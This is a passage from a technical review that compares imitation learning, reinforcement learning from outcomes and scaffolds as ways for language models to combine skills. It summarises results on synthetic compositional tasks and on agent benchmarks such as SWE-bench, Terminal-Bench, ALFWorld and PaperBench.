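Both functions come from a set of 25 in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Each function has a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model can't guess what it does from the name. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function at a time and had it work out results. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model to imitate the solutions, so it had to remember what each function does.

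In the next stage, the code stayed hidden. The researchers trained the model on combinations of functions from one group and tested it on combinations from another. The model had practised each test function separately but had never trained on a combination that included any of them.

They compared reinforcement learning on single functions with two ways of training on pairs. One was reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final string. The other repeatedly sampled solutions from the model, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to imitate them.

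| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to about 15%. Before this training, the model ignored all but one function in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did so, and its most common mistake was a wrong result for a single function. Accuracy still fell quickly as the number of functions grew. If the model applied each function independently with the same accuracy, its 64% score on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on three functions, but it scored 27%. Later steps may be harder because functions like g lengthen the string.

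The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned both the string functions and basic Countdown by imitation solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on combined string functions, with no Countdown problems, raised this to 35%. A model without the basic Countdown training failed completely.

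This is weaker evidence against imitation than it seems. The model imitated only solutions that it was able to write, and nobody gave it a better source's worked solutions to pairs. Keeping only correct solutions is also a simple form of outcome training. Reinforcement learning used the same kind of feedback much better, partly because it also makes failed attempts less likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in a small transformer whose entire training data the researchers controlled. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions helped early, but the gains then levelled off. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

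### Practice on single steps

He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which is whether outcome training on single steps teaches a model to carry out whole sequences. Their tasks use data structures, such as lists and search trees. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a compound problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

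They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single steps or sequences, for the same number of updates. Training on single steps improved performance on single steps but helped little with sequences. On sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, the model trained on single steps did about as badly as before training, no matter how often the operation changed. The model trained on sequences got better at sequences and did as well on single steps as the model trained only on those. Two models from other families showed the same pattern.

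A theory by He and colleagues explains how a model can do well on single steps and still fail at the whole sequence. Suppose a model inserts correctly into every list except those with 29 items. It gets 29 of 30 single insertions right, but it fails every time it builds a 30-item list one insertion at a time. The same can happen with an even lower single-step error rate if the sequence leads to situations that are rare in single-step practice.

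Other studies also found that practising skills separately is not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate maths skills improved those skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems combining two of them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of combined problems in the training. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused the string functions with a model that had already imitated solutions to three-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised its score on new four-function problems from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on three-function problems instead raised it to 42.6%.

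He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. A program wrote step-by-step solutions to sequences of insertions and deletions, and a model learned to reproduce them. The model did well on problems of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. The solutions all followed fixed templates, which may have contributed to its weaker results. In preliminary tests, making models report intermediate results in a set format had lowered their accuracy.

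This failure is about length, since the imitating model could combine the operations in problems of familiar size. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. In their Countdown experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning generalized both to larger expressions and to new arrangements of the operations.

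### Facts from memory and facts from a text

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies two broader skills, recalling facts learned in training and finding facts in a supplied text. The researchers invented thousands of biographies so that a model couldn't have learned the facts beforehand. One question is what the business partner of a magazine's chief editor does for a living. The text names the editor, but the model has to recall from training who the business partner is.

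Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained by imitation, either on the two skills separately or on about 181,000 questions that mixed them. The table shows accuracy on new mixed questions.

| Imitation training | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Includes an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Mixed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned the skills separately. It helped much less when the model had learned only one skill, and hardly at all when the model had started with mixed questions. On unfamiliar relations (links such as "business partner of"), the model scored more than twice as high after reinforcement learning as after further imitation on the same questions.

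Cheng and colleagues conclude that imitation on mixed questions leads to memorisation, and emphasise the 18%. The 76% is more relevant to combining *known* skills, because those questions put familiar relations in an order absent from the model's training data. After imitation training, the model answered most of them correctly, although it needed many examples.

### When no attempt succeeds

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows what can happen when outcome training has no successes to reward. Its problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around after 10, and each number has an invented name. Some problems ask for the result of several operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. A combined problem links several of these, each using the answer to the one before.

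The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate solutions to single problems, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, which brought no improvement. When the imitation data also included two-part problems, the same reinforcement learning improved performance substantially. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Anqi Qu (2026) tried to predict which result to expect. In *Primitives and Paths*, operation F moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. The test problems contain two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu trained three small models by imitation, each on a different mixture of examples, and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. Each cell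 in the table shows accuracy on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

| What the model had imitated | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |
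| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |

Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning: how often the model solves a whole problem in many attempts, and how reliably it performs each operation separately. If it does well on both, reinforcement learning should mainly make it more consistent. If it performs the operations reliably but never solves a whole problem, it may need training on examples of combined operations first. If it can't perform one of the operations, it should be trained on that operation.

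The whole-problem measurement correctly predicted the results for 17 of the 18 combinations of model and imitation data that Qu tested. All nine that had solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts improved, and eight of the nine that had solved none did not. The exception was Gemma after separate training on F and G. Qu later found that it could occasionally solve six of the 2,000 training problems, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

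How well a model performed the operations separately was a poor predictor of whether it would learn from rewards. Both Qwen models performed F and G perfectly but learned nothing from rewards. The models in the last row almost always failed G when tested on it alone, yet they used it inside longer solutions and improved. Models therefore don't always need to master each skill separately first, although Cheng and colleagues describe this as a strict prerequisite. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring separate skills improves the prediction.

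### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the models could already succeed. Yuan and colleagues' Llama model solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning on pairs. It had also been trained on a lot of code in which one function uses another's result, so only the particular combinations in the experiment were new to it. Cheng and colleagues' model answered 24% to 35% of mixed questions before any training on them. Its training on the separate skills had included chains of two to five relations, so it could already carry an answer from one step to the next and only had to learn to switch between memory and text.

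The length of the training problems matters too. Yuan and colleagues rewarded solutions to two-part problems, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three to five parts. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at two-part problems and 0.1% of its attempts at four-part problems. With the eight attempts per problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, it would have at least one success to learn from on 57% of the two-part problems and 0.8% of the four-part ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues might have gotten a different result if they had started with two parts.

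Their imitation stage may also have narrowed the range of solutions the model later generated, because it trained the model for 20 passes on 2,048 solutions in a few fixed formats.

The rewards differed less. Most of the studies rewarded only the final answer, but Qu also required every intermediate string to be correct, which makes success rarer and rules out lucky guesses.

When there are fewer skills, imitation examples can cover more of their combinations. Only 22 sequences of two to four operations contain both F and G, so 300 examples could include each one several times. Gemma's 96% after imitation alone is therefore weaker evidence that it can handle new combinations. By contrast, 25 string functions give 625 ordered pairs and 15,625 ordered triples, even if each function has only one setting.

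The results still conflict on whether imitating combined examples prepares a model for reinforcement learning. In Cheng and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning added almost nothing after the model had imitated mixed questions, even when it had seen only a tenth of them. In Kong and colleagues' study, imitating combined solutions was a better starting point than imitating single functions. One possible explanation, though neither study tests it, is that Cheng and colleagues' questions also test recall of thousands of invented facts, which the model may have learned poorly from mixed questions.

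Together, the experiments suggest that training has to include combinations of skills, and that rewards are only one way to include them. Qu's models learned a great deal by imitating worked combinations before they received any reward. Outcome training was most useful for extending what models had learned by imitation to longer problems, or to combinations with no worked examples.

### Skills without a list

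In all these experiments, the researchers knew which skills a problem needed because they had invented the problem, but real tasks don't come with a list of skills. When the programmer working on the online shop realises that a refund should use the exchange rate from the day of purchase, she might be using one skill, or combining knowledge of accounting, databases and customers. Two people could divide her work into different skills and reach opposite conclusions about whether a model already had them.

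Most of the problems also state which operations to apply and in what order. A programmer has to work that out, and may discover halfway through that she needs to do something she has never done before. He et al. tested their sequence-trained model on tasks that needed new skills, such as sorting points in two dimensions instead of one, and found only modest gains.

A small test by He and colleagues comes closer to practical work. They trained a model to turn requests into calls to software functions, such as one that looks up the weather. Training on requests that needed one call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. The available functions are a ready-made list of skills, which is unusual.

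### Letting a program combine the skills

A model that can't combine f and g may not need to, because a scaffold can split g(f(hello)) into one model call that applies f to "hello" and another that applies g to the result, "helo". Yuan and colleagues' model got about 90% of single functions right after reinforcement learning on them. If it kept that accuracy in separate calls, the scaffold would solve 81% of two-function problems, 73% of three-function problems and 66% of four-function problems. Without a scaffold, reinforcement learning on pairs reached 64%, 27% and about 15%. The scaffold estimates are optimistic because intermediate strings can be longer than those the model practised on. The 90% accuracy also depended on outcome training.

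This works because the problem states the order of the functions. In Countdown, even with a scaffold, the model would still have to work out which operations to use, which is the difficult part.

A program can also combine a model's answers to create new training examples, much as in iterated amplification. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small transformer find routes through single rooms, and a program joined the routes into solutions for larger buildings. The model learned to imitate these solutions, and the process continued for buildings of up to 13 rooms. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended up averaging 81% on 2 to 13 rooms. One that started with 80% ended up at 19%, because its mistakes went into the training data.

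The rule for joining the answers also has to be right. In an addition task, the program added blocks of digits separately and put the sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the sums are 33 and 105, which it joined into 33105 instead of 3405. Training on such mistakes eventually made the model worse. When the researchers discarded the examples with a carry between blocks, the model kept improving and learned to handle those carries itself.

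Shin and colleagues also trained models briefly to imitate examples made this way before starting reinforcement learning. This helped most on tasks where the models' own attempts rarely succeeded.

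## Scaffolded and outcome-trained agents compared on the same tasks

In the currency job, each test result changes what the programmer does next, so nobody can write down the order of the steps beforehand. An agent handles this by choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. Agent benchmarks are the most direct way to compare scaffolds with outcome training, but few published comparisons keep the model, the tools and the compute the same.

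### One turn of the loop

Many agent scaffolds use a prompting method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022), short for reasoning and acting. The method adds language to the list of things the model can do. Besides acting, it can write a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world. Suppose someone asks when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, and the model can search an encyclopedia, look up a phrase on the current page, or finish with an answer. One turn then goes like this:

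1. **Think.** The model writes that it first has to find out who wrote the book.
2. **Act.** It writes search[The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas]. The scaffold recognises the format and runs the search.
3. **Observe.** The scaffold adds the start of the article, which names John Boyne, to the model's text and calls the model again.

On the second turn, the model writes that it needs Boyne's date of birth and searches for him. On the third, it finishes with the answer 1971. In the notation of *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), the model chooses action aₜ from the context cₜ, which contains all earlier actions and observations. A thought âₜ only extends that context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and it affects the result only through what the model writes afterwards.

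This loop doesn't train the model. The original prompts contained a few worked examples, which people made by typing their thoughts above the actions they took. The model imitates those short steps, and the loop strings them together so that each step can draw on the whole record. Yao and colleagues already suggested adding reinforcement learning.

It is less clear that the thoughts cause ReAct's gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined the method on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. The gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the method. A low ReAct score may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of examples.

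### Diamonds in Minecraft

The video game Minecraft was an early test for both scaffolded and outcome-trained agents. A player who wants diamond tools has to gather wood, then stone, then iron, and make a better pickaxe at each stage before they can mine diamonds.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used a small amount of labelled play to train a model that infers a player's key presses and mouse movements from video. They used that model to label a huge collection of online videos, then trained an agent to imitate the players in them. After further training by imitation and reinforcement learning, their agents were the first reported to craft diamond tools, which can take a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues describe such tasks as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning.

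In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, a scaffold around GPT-4 that does not change the model's weights. GPT-4 writes short programs that play Minecraft. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), the scaffold stores the useful programs as skills and retrieves them for later tasks. Voyager reached diamond tools, though not in every run. In the same year, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that DreamerV3 had collected diamonds by reinforcement learning alone, without human recordings.

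The three agents are hard to rank because their controls and tasks differed. The VPT agent worked from the screen and operated the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second. Voyager's programs called ready-made commands for walking, mining and crafting, so one line of code could replace hundreds of the VPT agent's actions. GPT-4's training data presumably also included a lot of text about Minecraft. DreamerV3 worked from images, but it chose from a short list of actions that included crafting an item in a single step, and its designers made blocks break faster. It only had to collect a diamond, while the other two had to make something from it. DreamerV3 therefore doesn't refute what Baker and colleagues wrote about learning from scratch, since they meant learning with a mouse and keyboard.

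### Software repair by a fixed route

SWE-bench collects real problem reports from software projects on GitHub. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. By 2024, developers had built dozens of agents for it, some of which took 30 or 40 turns per problem. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the model needed to choose its own steps at all. They worried that agents use tools badly, wander, and let one wrong step spoil all the later ones. Their alternative has a fixed order:

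1. Show the model the names of all the files and ask which look suspicious. Then show outlines of those files and ask which functions matter, and finally show the code and ask where to edit.
2. Sample four sets of places to edit, and write ten patches for each set.
3. Write many tests that reproduce the reported fault, and keep the most common one that does.
4. Discard the patches that do worst on the project's existing tests or fail the new one, and submit the most common patch among the rest.

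With GPT-4o, this workflow fixed 32% of 300 problems for an average of $0.70 each. Among agents with public code that used the same model, AutoCodeRover fixed 31%, Moatless 25% and SWE-agent 18%. One commercial agent has a reported score of 38% with GPT-4o but no public record of its steps.

Agentless and Moatless both used GPT-4o on the same problems, but with different amounts of effort. Agentless wrote 40 patches per problem, while Moatless spent only $0.14. The comparison is also between two kinds of composition and includes no outcome-trained agent. GPT-4o came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model and probably had little or no outcome training, so the results are fairly good evidence of what a scaffold could get from such a model.

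The workflow lost some of the correct locations at each step. The right files were among the candidates for 82% of problems, the right functions for 58%, and the exact places to edit for about half. The workflow never returns to an earlier step, so it can't recover a file it missed. Showing whole files instead of outlines lowered the figure for functions to 54% and cost seven times as much. The tests were also unreliable. Of 213 that seemed to reproduce the fault, only 94 showed it as resolved when Xia and colleagues applied the correct fix.

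Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, used a similar workflow to train a model. They first trained the base model Qwen2.5-72B on about 150 billion tokens, largely problem reports and the code changes people made in response. The model then learned to imitate worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Finally, it was trained with rewards for the editing step alone, where a patch received a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 otherwise. This last stage is outcome training, but each reward covered a single long reply instead of a run of many actions.

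In the workflow, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 problems, with one patch and one test per problem, and 60.4% with 40 of each. The developers then trained it to imitate 5,016 agent runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 48.6% in a single attempt as an agent, without reinforcement learning on agent runs.

After training on the same 5,016 runs, the plain base model produced 578 fixes over three passes through the 500 problems, while Kimi-Dev produced 718. Of the 140 extra fixes, 121 were in place when the agent finished its first edit, before it had rerun any tests. Practice on short steps had mostly made the model better at those steps, and it kept that advantage when it had to arrange the steps itself. Kimi-Dev needed 1/48 as much agent data to match the base model's best score. Reinforcement learning was probably not the main reason for Kimi-Dev's advantage,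 because the version from just before that training did about as well in most of these tests.

The results also favour letting the model choose its steps. Ten attempts as an agent solved 74.0% of the problems at least once, slightly more than 30 attempts in the workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% in one attempt as an agent, close to the 50.8% it scored in a workflow with 40 patches and 40 tests.

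### Rewards for finished terminal tasks

Terminal agents type commands into a computer and read the output, so they can be rewarded by testing the computer's final state. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scaffold as simple as possible. The model reasons, issues one command, sees the output and whether the command succeeded, and repeats this until it reports that it has finished. The reward is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise.

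A language model wrote the 3,255 training tasks, such as sorting log files and setting up databases. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on new, similar tasks from 10.7% to 53.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of human-written tasks, the same training raised it only from 2.2% to 3.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model that had first imitated 15,000 runs by a stronger model went from 1.1% to 6.7%.

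In 39% of its failures on Terminal-Bench, this better model kept repeating the same commands. After the first error, about half the commands in successful runs were new, compared with 18% in the looping runs. These agents were trained on runs of at most 16 turns and then allowed up to 64, so learning to finish short tasks had not taught them to recover from errors in longer ones.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and measured it after each stage in the same scaffold.

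| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, 100 tasks | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, 46 tasks, average score | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

Imitation here meant a form of fine-tuning on selected successful runs, so it already depended partly on outcomes. The comparison is otherwise well controlled, though the developers tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten training steps and reported the best result, which slightly inflates its score. They also didn't check how much the results would have improved with more imitation training.

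The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, where reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks, the rate rose only from 30% to 33%. The trained agent also averaged 94 turns per task, up from 31.

In an earlier attempt, the developers started from the original model and rewarded only complete success. They reached 47.2%, less than imitation alone. They then started from the model trained by imitation and gave partial credit for each test that passed. The tasks also changed, so it isn't certain which change mattered most. But a model learns almost nothing from a reward it almost never earns, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues found with problems of three to five parts.

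### Searching the web

The questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them correctly by itself and 1.9% with a browser. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained to browse, answered 51.5% correctly.

The gap may not be due to outcome training alone, because the two systems had different starting models and budgets, and OpenAI had also trained Deep Research on material meant to prepare it for this kind of question. On the same test, o1, a reasoning model with no browser, answered 9.9% of the questions correctly. Outcome training on reasoning therefore helped more than giving a browser to a model that hadn't learned to search persistently.

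Results from better-matched tests vary widely by model. *CAFE* (2026) used BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents so that every agent searches the same material. Qwen2.5-7B answered 4.4% of the questions with prompting alone, 5.3% after imitation, and 6.8% when reinforcement learning was added. Both kinds of training had used other search tasks, and this small model's accuracy remained low after both.

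Training agents on web tasks can greatly improve their success rate. *DynaWeb* (2026) tested agents on live websites. Llama-3.1-8B completed 2.4% of the tasks when prompted to reason step by step, while an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning completed 38.7%. GPT-4o, a far stronger model, completed 31.1% without such training. A user who already had a strong model could therefore get most of the trained agent's success rate with prompting, at a higher price per task.

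### Changing only the scaffold

A model's score can also change a lot without any change to its weights. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) ran OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B with four versions of a browser. One change reduced the number of browser tools, and the other passed on only the parts of each page relevant to the current goal.

| Browser | GAIA | XBench |
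|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Fewer tools | 55.3% | 40.0% |
| Relevant extracts only | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Both changes | 73.8% | 71.0% |

GAIA and XBench are sets of questions that require several steps of research. A gain of 27 to 31 percentage points is as large as many gains from outcome training, and most of it came from keeping irrelevant text out of the model's context. This fits the evidence from puzzles and repetitive tasks that a cluttered context causes mistakes.

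The T1 paper gives a similar warning about terminal tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 54.8% in the T1 developers' scaffold and 77.3% on a public leaderboard, where it ran in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. That 22.5-point difference is larger than the 14.6 points that reinforcement learning added to T1's score. The scaffold may not account for all of it, because the two tests may have allowed different amounts of time and reasoning. Still, T1's lead over GPT-5.4 in the first scaffold is weak evidence that T1 is the better agent, especially since T1 had trained in that scaffold and GPT-5.4 hadn't.

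Rodionov held the model fixed more carefully, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, two recent OpenAI models. He changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it had difficulty. A small program then sent it a message restating the goal and instructing it to continue, without any advice. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, this raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. On practical terminal tasks, the effect was small, positive in some cases and negative in others.

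A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent, though it contained only a way of organising the work and no extra facts about the games. The general agent already had a rule about when to restart a game. Rodionov had a script apply that rule instead of the model, and this simple change closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap. Outcome training had apparently not made these strong models fully reliable at following a known rule every time, a task better suited to a program. The better-scoring versions also used more tokens, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

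### The same model with a scaffold and with rewards

Two papers from late 2026 each compare prompting methods with reinforcement learning on the same model and tasks. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, and *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Both included ALFWorld, and *SkillScaffold* also included WebShop, a simulated shop in which the agent has to find a product that fits a description.

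Among the prompting methods, ReAct runs the plain agent loop, and Reflexion has the agent write notes on what went wrong before it tries again. Other prompting methods store lessons from earlier tasks and retrieve them later. GRPO is DeepSeek's relative scoring method, and GiGPO is a variant that also compares single actions. The last row combines reinforcement learning with written advice that the agent receives only during training.

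| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | WebShop, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.8% | 35.6% | 16.1% |
| Reflexion | 21.8% | 39.3% | 19.8% |
| Best method with stored lessons | Not tested | 45.2% | 21.6% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 85.6% | 36.5% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 76.7% | 40.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with temporary advice | 93.9% | 94.8% | 45.1% |

Both reinforcement learning methods beat the best prompting method by more than 14 points in every column. Which of the two scores higher depends on the model, so a ten-point difference between such methods may not mean much.

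This comparison uses the same model, tools and test tasks throughout, which most comparisons do not, but the agents had different amounts of experience. In the SkillScaffold experiments, the trained agents practised on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks of the same six types as the test, while ReAct had only its prompt. The methods with stored lessons could also draw on earlier attempts, and they gained up to ten points over ReAct, but a few retrieved notes hold much less information than a change to billions of weights.

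GRPO helped less on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that part of its advantage came from practice on particular kinds of task. The agents trained on two kinds of electricity task in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments. On new examples of those two kinds, GRPO raised the success rate from 19% with the scaffold alone to 93%. On related kinds that the agents hadn't practised, the rate rose from 11% to 44%. That is still four times the scaffold's score, so the agents had learned something more general than the answers to particular tasks.

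Neither ALFWorld table includes an agent that imitated good runs of the same tasks, which is the most important comparison for composed imitation. Zhong and colleagues do include one for τ²-Bench, where an agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company while following each company's rules. Conversations can last up to 160 steps.

| Method, Qwen3-8B | Airline | Shop | Telephone company | Average |
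|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 17.8% | 35.5% | 7.6% | 20.3% |
| Imitation | 41.0% | 40.1% | 56.6% | 45.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 45.8% | 57.2% | 77.0% | 60.0% |

Imitation alone produced 64% of the total gain. It produced almost all of the gain on the airline tasks but only about a fifth on the shop tasks. The imitation data was synthetic, so the table doesn't show what the model would have learned from recordings of human staff.

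The comparison is also uncertain because of the starting models. Qwen3-8B had learned partly by imitating larger models that had outcome training, so its ReAct score already benefits from that training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 2024, is probably less affected by this problem, and its gap is even wider. But it completes only 4% of the tasks without a scaffold, which leaves a scaffold very little to combine. ReAct's score nearly tripled from the smaller model to the larger one, while GRPO's rose by less than a fifth because it had less room to rise. Neither paper tested whether a much stronger model would close the gap by prompting alone.

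### Advice that developers take away after training

In the last row of the ALFWorld comparison, scaffolding and outcome training work together. The reason for combining them is that methods such as GRPO learn nothing from a task when all attempts fail, or when all succeed. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If a hint raises its success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%.

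AutoScaffold uses GPT-5.5 as a teacher to write the hints. Every ten training steps, the teacher reads the student's attempts, identifies why they fail, and writes short strategies for whole types of task. In one task, which required examining an object under a lamp, the student often found the object or the lamp but failed to bring them together. The teacher wrote a strategy of taking the object to the lamp, switching the lamp on and then looking. The system tests each new strategy on reserved training tasks before using it. At most half of the groups of attempts receive a strategy, and the student gets none at test time.

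Reinforcement learning with hints scored 93.9%, compared with 86.7% without them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the lower figure from another paper, which seems to have averaged the six types of task differently. Their own method of averaging would give 84.6%. The hints helped less in other fields, adding four percentage points on search questions and 1.4 on mathematics.

Badly managed hints did more harm than good:

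| Version on ALFWorld | Success without hints |
|---|---|
| Full method | 93.9% |
| No hints during training | 86.7% |
| Hints in every attempt | 86.0% |
| Teacher sees a fixed sample of failures | 85.3% |
| Untested hints | 79.8% |
| One fixed set of hints throughout | 78.6% |

A student that always has help doesn't practise working without it. The fixed set came from another project and could not be adjusted to the student's progress, which may explain why it did worst. In a separate check, the researchers stopped training at several points and continued from each for 20 more steps with newly revised hints, with old hints, and with none. The newly revised hints gave the best results every time.

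This evidence is weakened by the choice of teacher. GPT-5.5 is far stronger than the student and has had outcome training of its own, so some of what the student learned came from that training. SkillScaffold avoids this problem by having the 8-billion-parameter model write its own advice. The model attempts a task four times, writes four pieces of advice based on the results, and estimates how much each would have made the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If the best estimate is positive, the model makes four more attempts with that advice; otherwise, it tries again without advice.

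Giving advice only when it was expected to help worked better than always giving it. In a preliminary test, the model succeeded 61.8% of the time without advice and 60.1% with a randomly chosen piece. Always using the piece with the best estimate gave 63.0%, and using it only when the estimate was positive gave 67.6%. Advice helped on tasks the model usually failed and tended to hurt on tasks it could already do. When training always used the piece with the best estimate, even if that estimate wasn't positive, the final ALFWorld score fell from 94.8% to 85.8%, no better than plain GRPO.

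Some systems keep using stored skills after training and come to depend on them. Evolving-RL, another method in the same comparison, scored 41.8% on WebShop with its stored skills and 27.7% without them.

Temporary advice resembles a round of iterated amplification, except that the model doesn't learn to imitate every assisted answer. Training reinforces only some of the assisted runs, selected by their results on the test at the end of each task.

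### What imitation contributed to a twelve-hour task

In PaperBench, an agent must read a machine-learning paper and reproduce its experiments in code. Another model grades the result against a detailed list of criteria. A full attempt can take 12 hours and fill the model's context many times. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model for this task and measured its performance after each stage of training.

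| Stage | Average score | Turns | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General imitation training | 38.6 | 115 | 1.5 |
| Imitation of long runs | 55.9 | 733 | 8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 | | |
| Then a 4-hour limit | 58.7 | | |
| Then a 6-hour limit | 62.6 | | |

The long runs came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and were too long to train on whole, so Liu and colleagues cut them into pieces. Each piece begins with the task and the agent's reading of the paper, continues with a stretch of later work, and overlaps with the previous piece. The model thus learned a very long task from short pieces. Unlike ten-minute stretches of unrelated work, these pieces came from complete runs and always included the opening. Some show what to do in the eighth hour, when the code exists and an experiment has just failed.

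Imitating these runs provided 72% of the total gain, and reinforcement learning the other 28%. For T1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, imitation provided 28% and reinforcement learning 72%. The difference probably comes more from the circumstances than from the methods. KLong had an excellent teacher, which scored 69.8 on PaperBench, and its first model stopped after an hour and a half. Reinforcement learning was also unusually hard for KLong, because a single attempt takes so long that the developers had to cut most of them short. T1 started from a model that could already do almost half of its tasks, and its attempts were quick to run and check.

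The order of training also affects the shares. Both projects used imitation first, so its share includes the easier gains, and neither tried reinforcement learning first on the same data.

KLong's reinforcement learning added little outside PaperBench. The number of solved problems rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of hard terminal tasks, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a test of security work. Several of these differences could be due to chance.

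Like most of the agents here, KLong learned to imitate a model, in its case Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of the agents compared in this field, only VPT learned its long runs from recordings of people, while Kimi-Dev learned from people's finished code. Nobody has a few thousand recordings of researchers spending 12 hours reproducing a paper, failed experiments included. Claude could produce such records on demand, and its developers had trained it well enough that many were worth copying. After imitation, KLong still scored about 14 points below Claude on PaperBench, and reinforcement learning closed roughly half of that gap.

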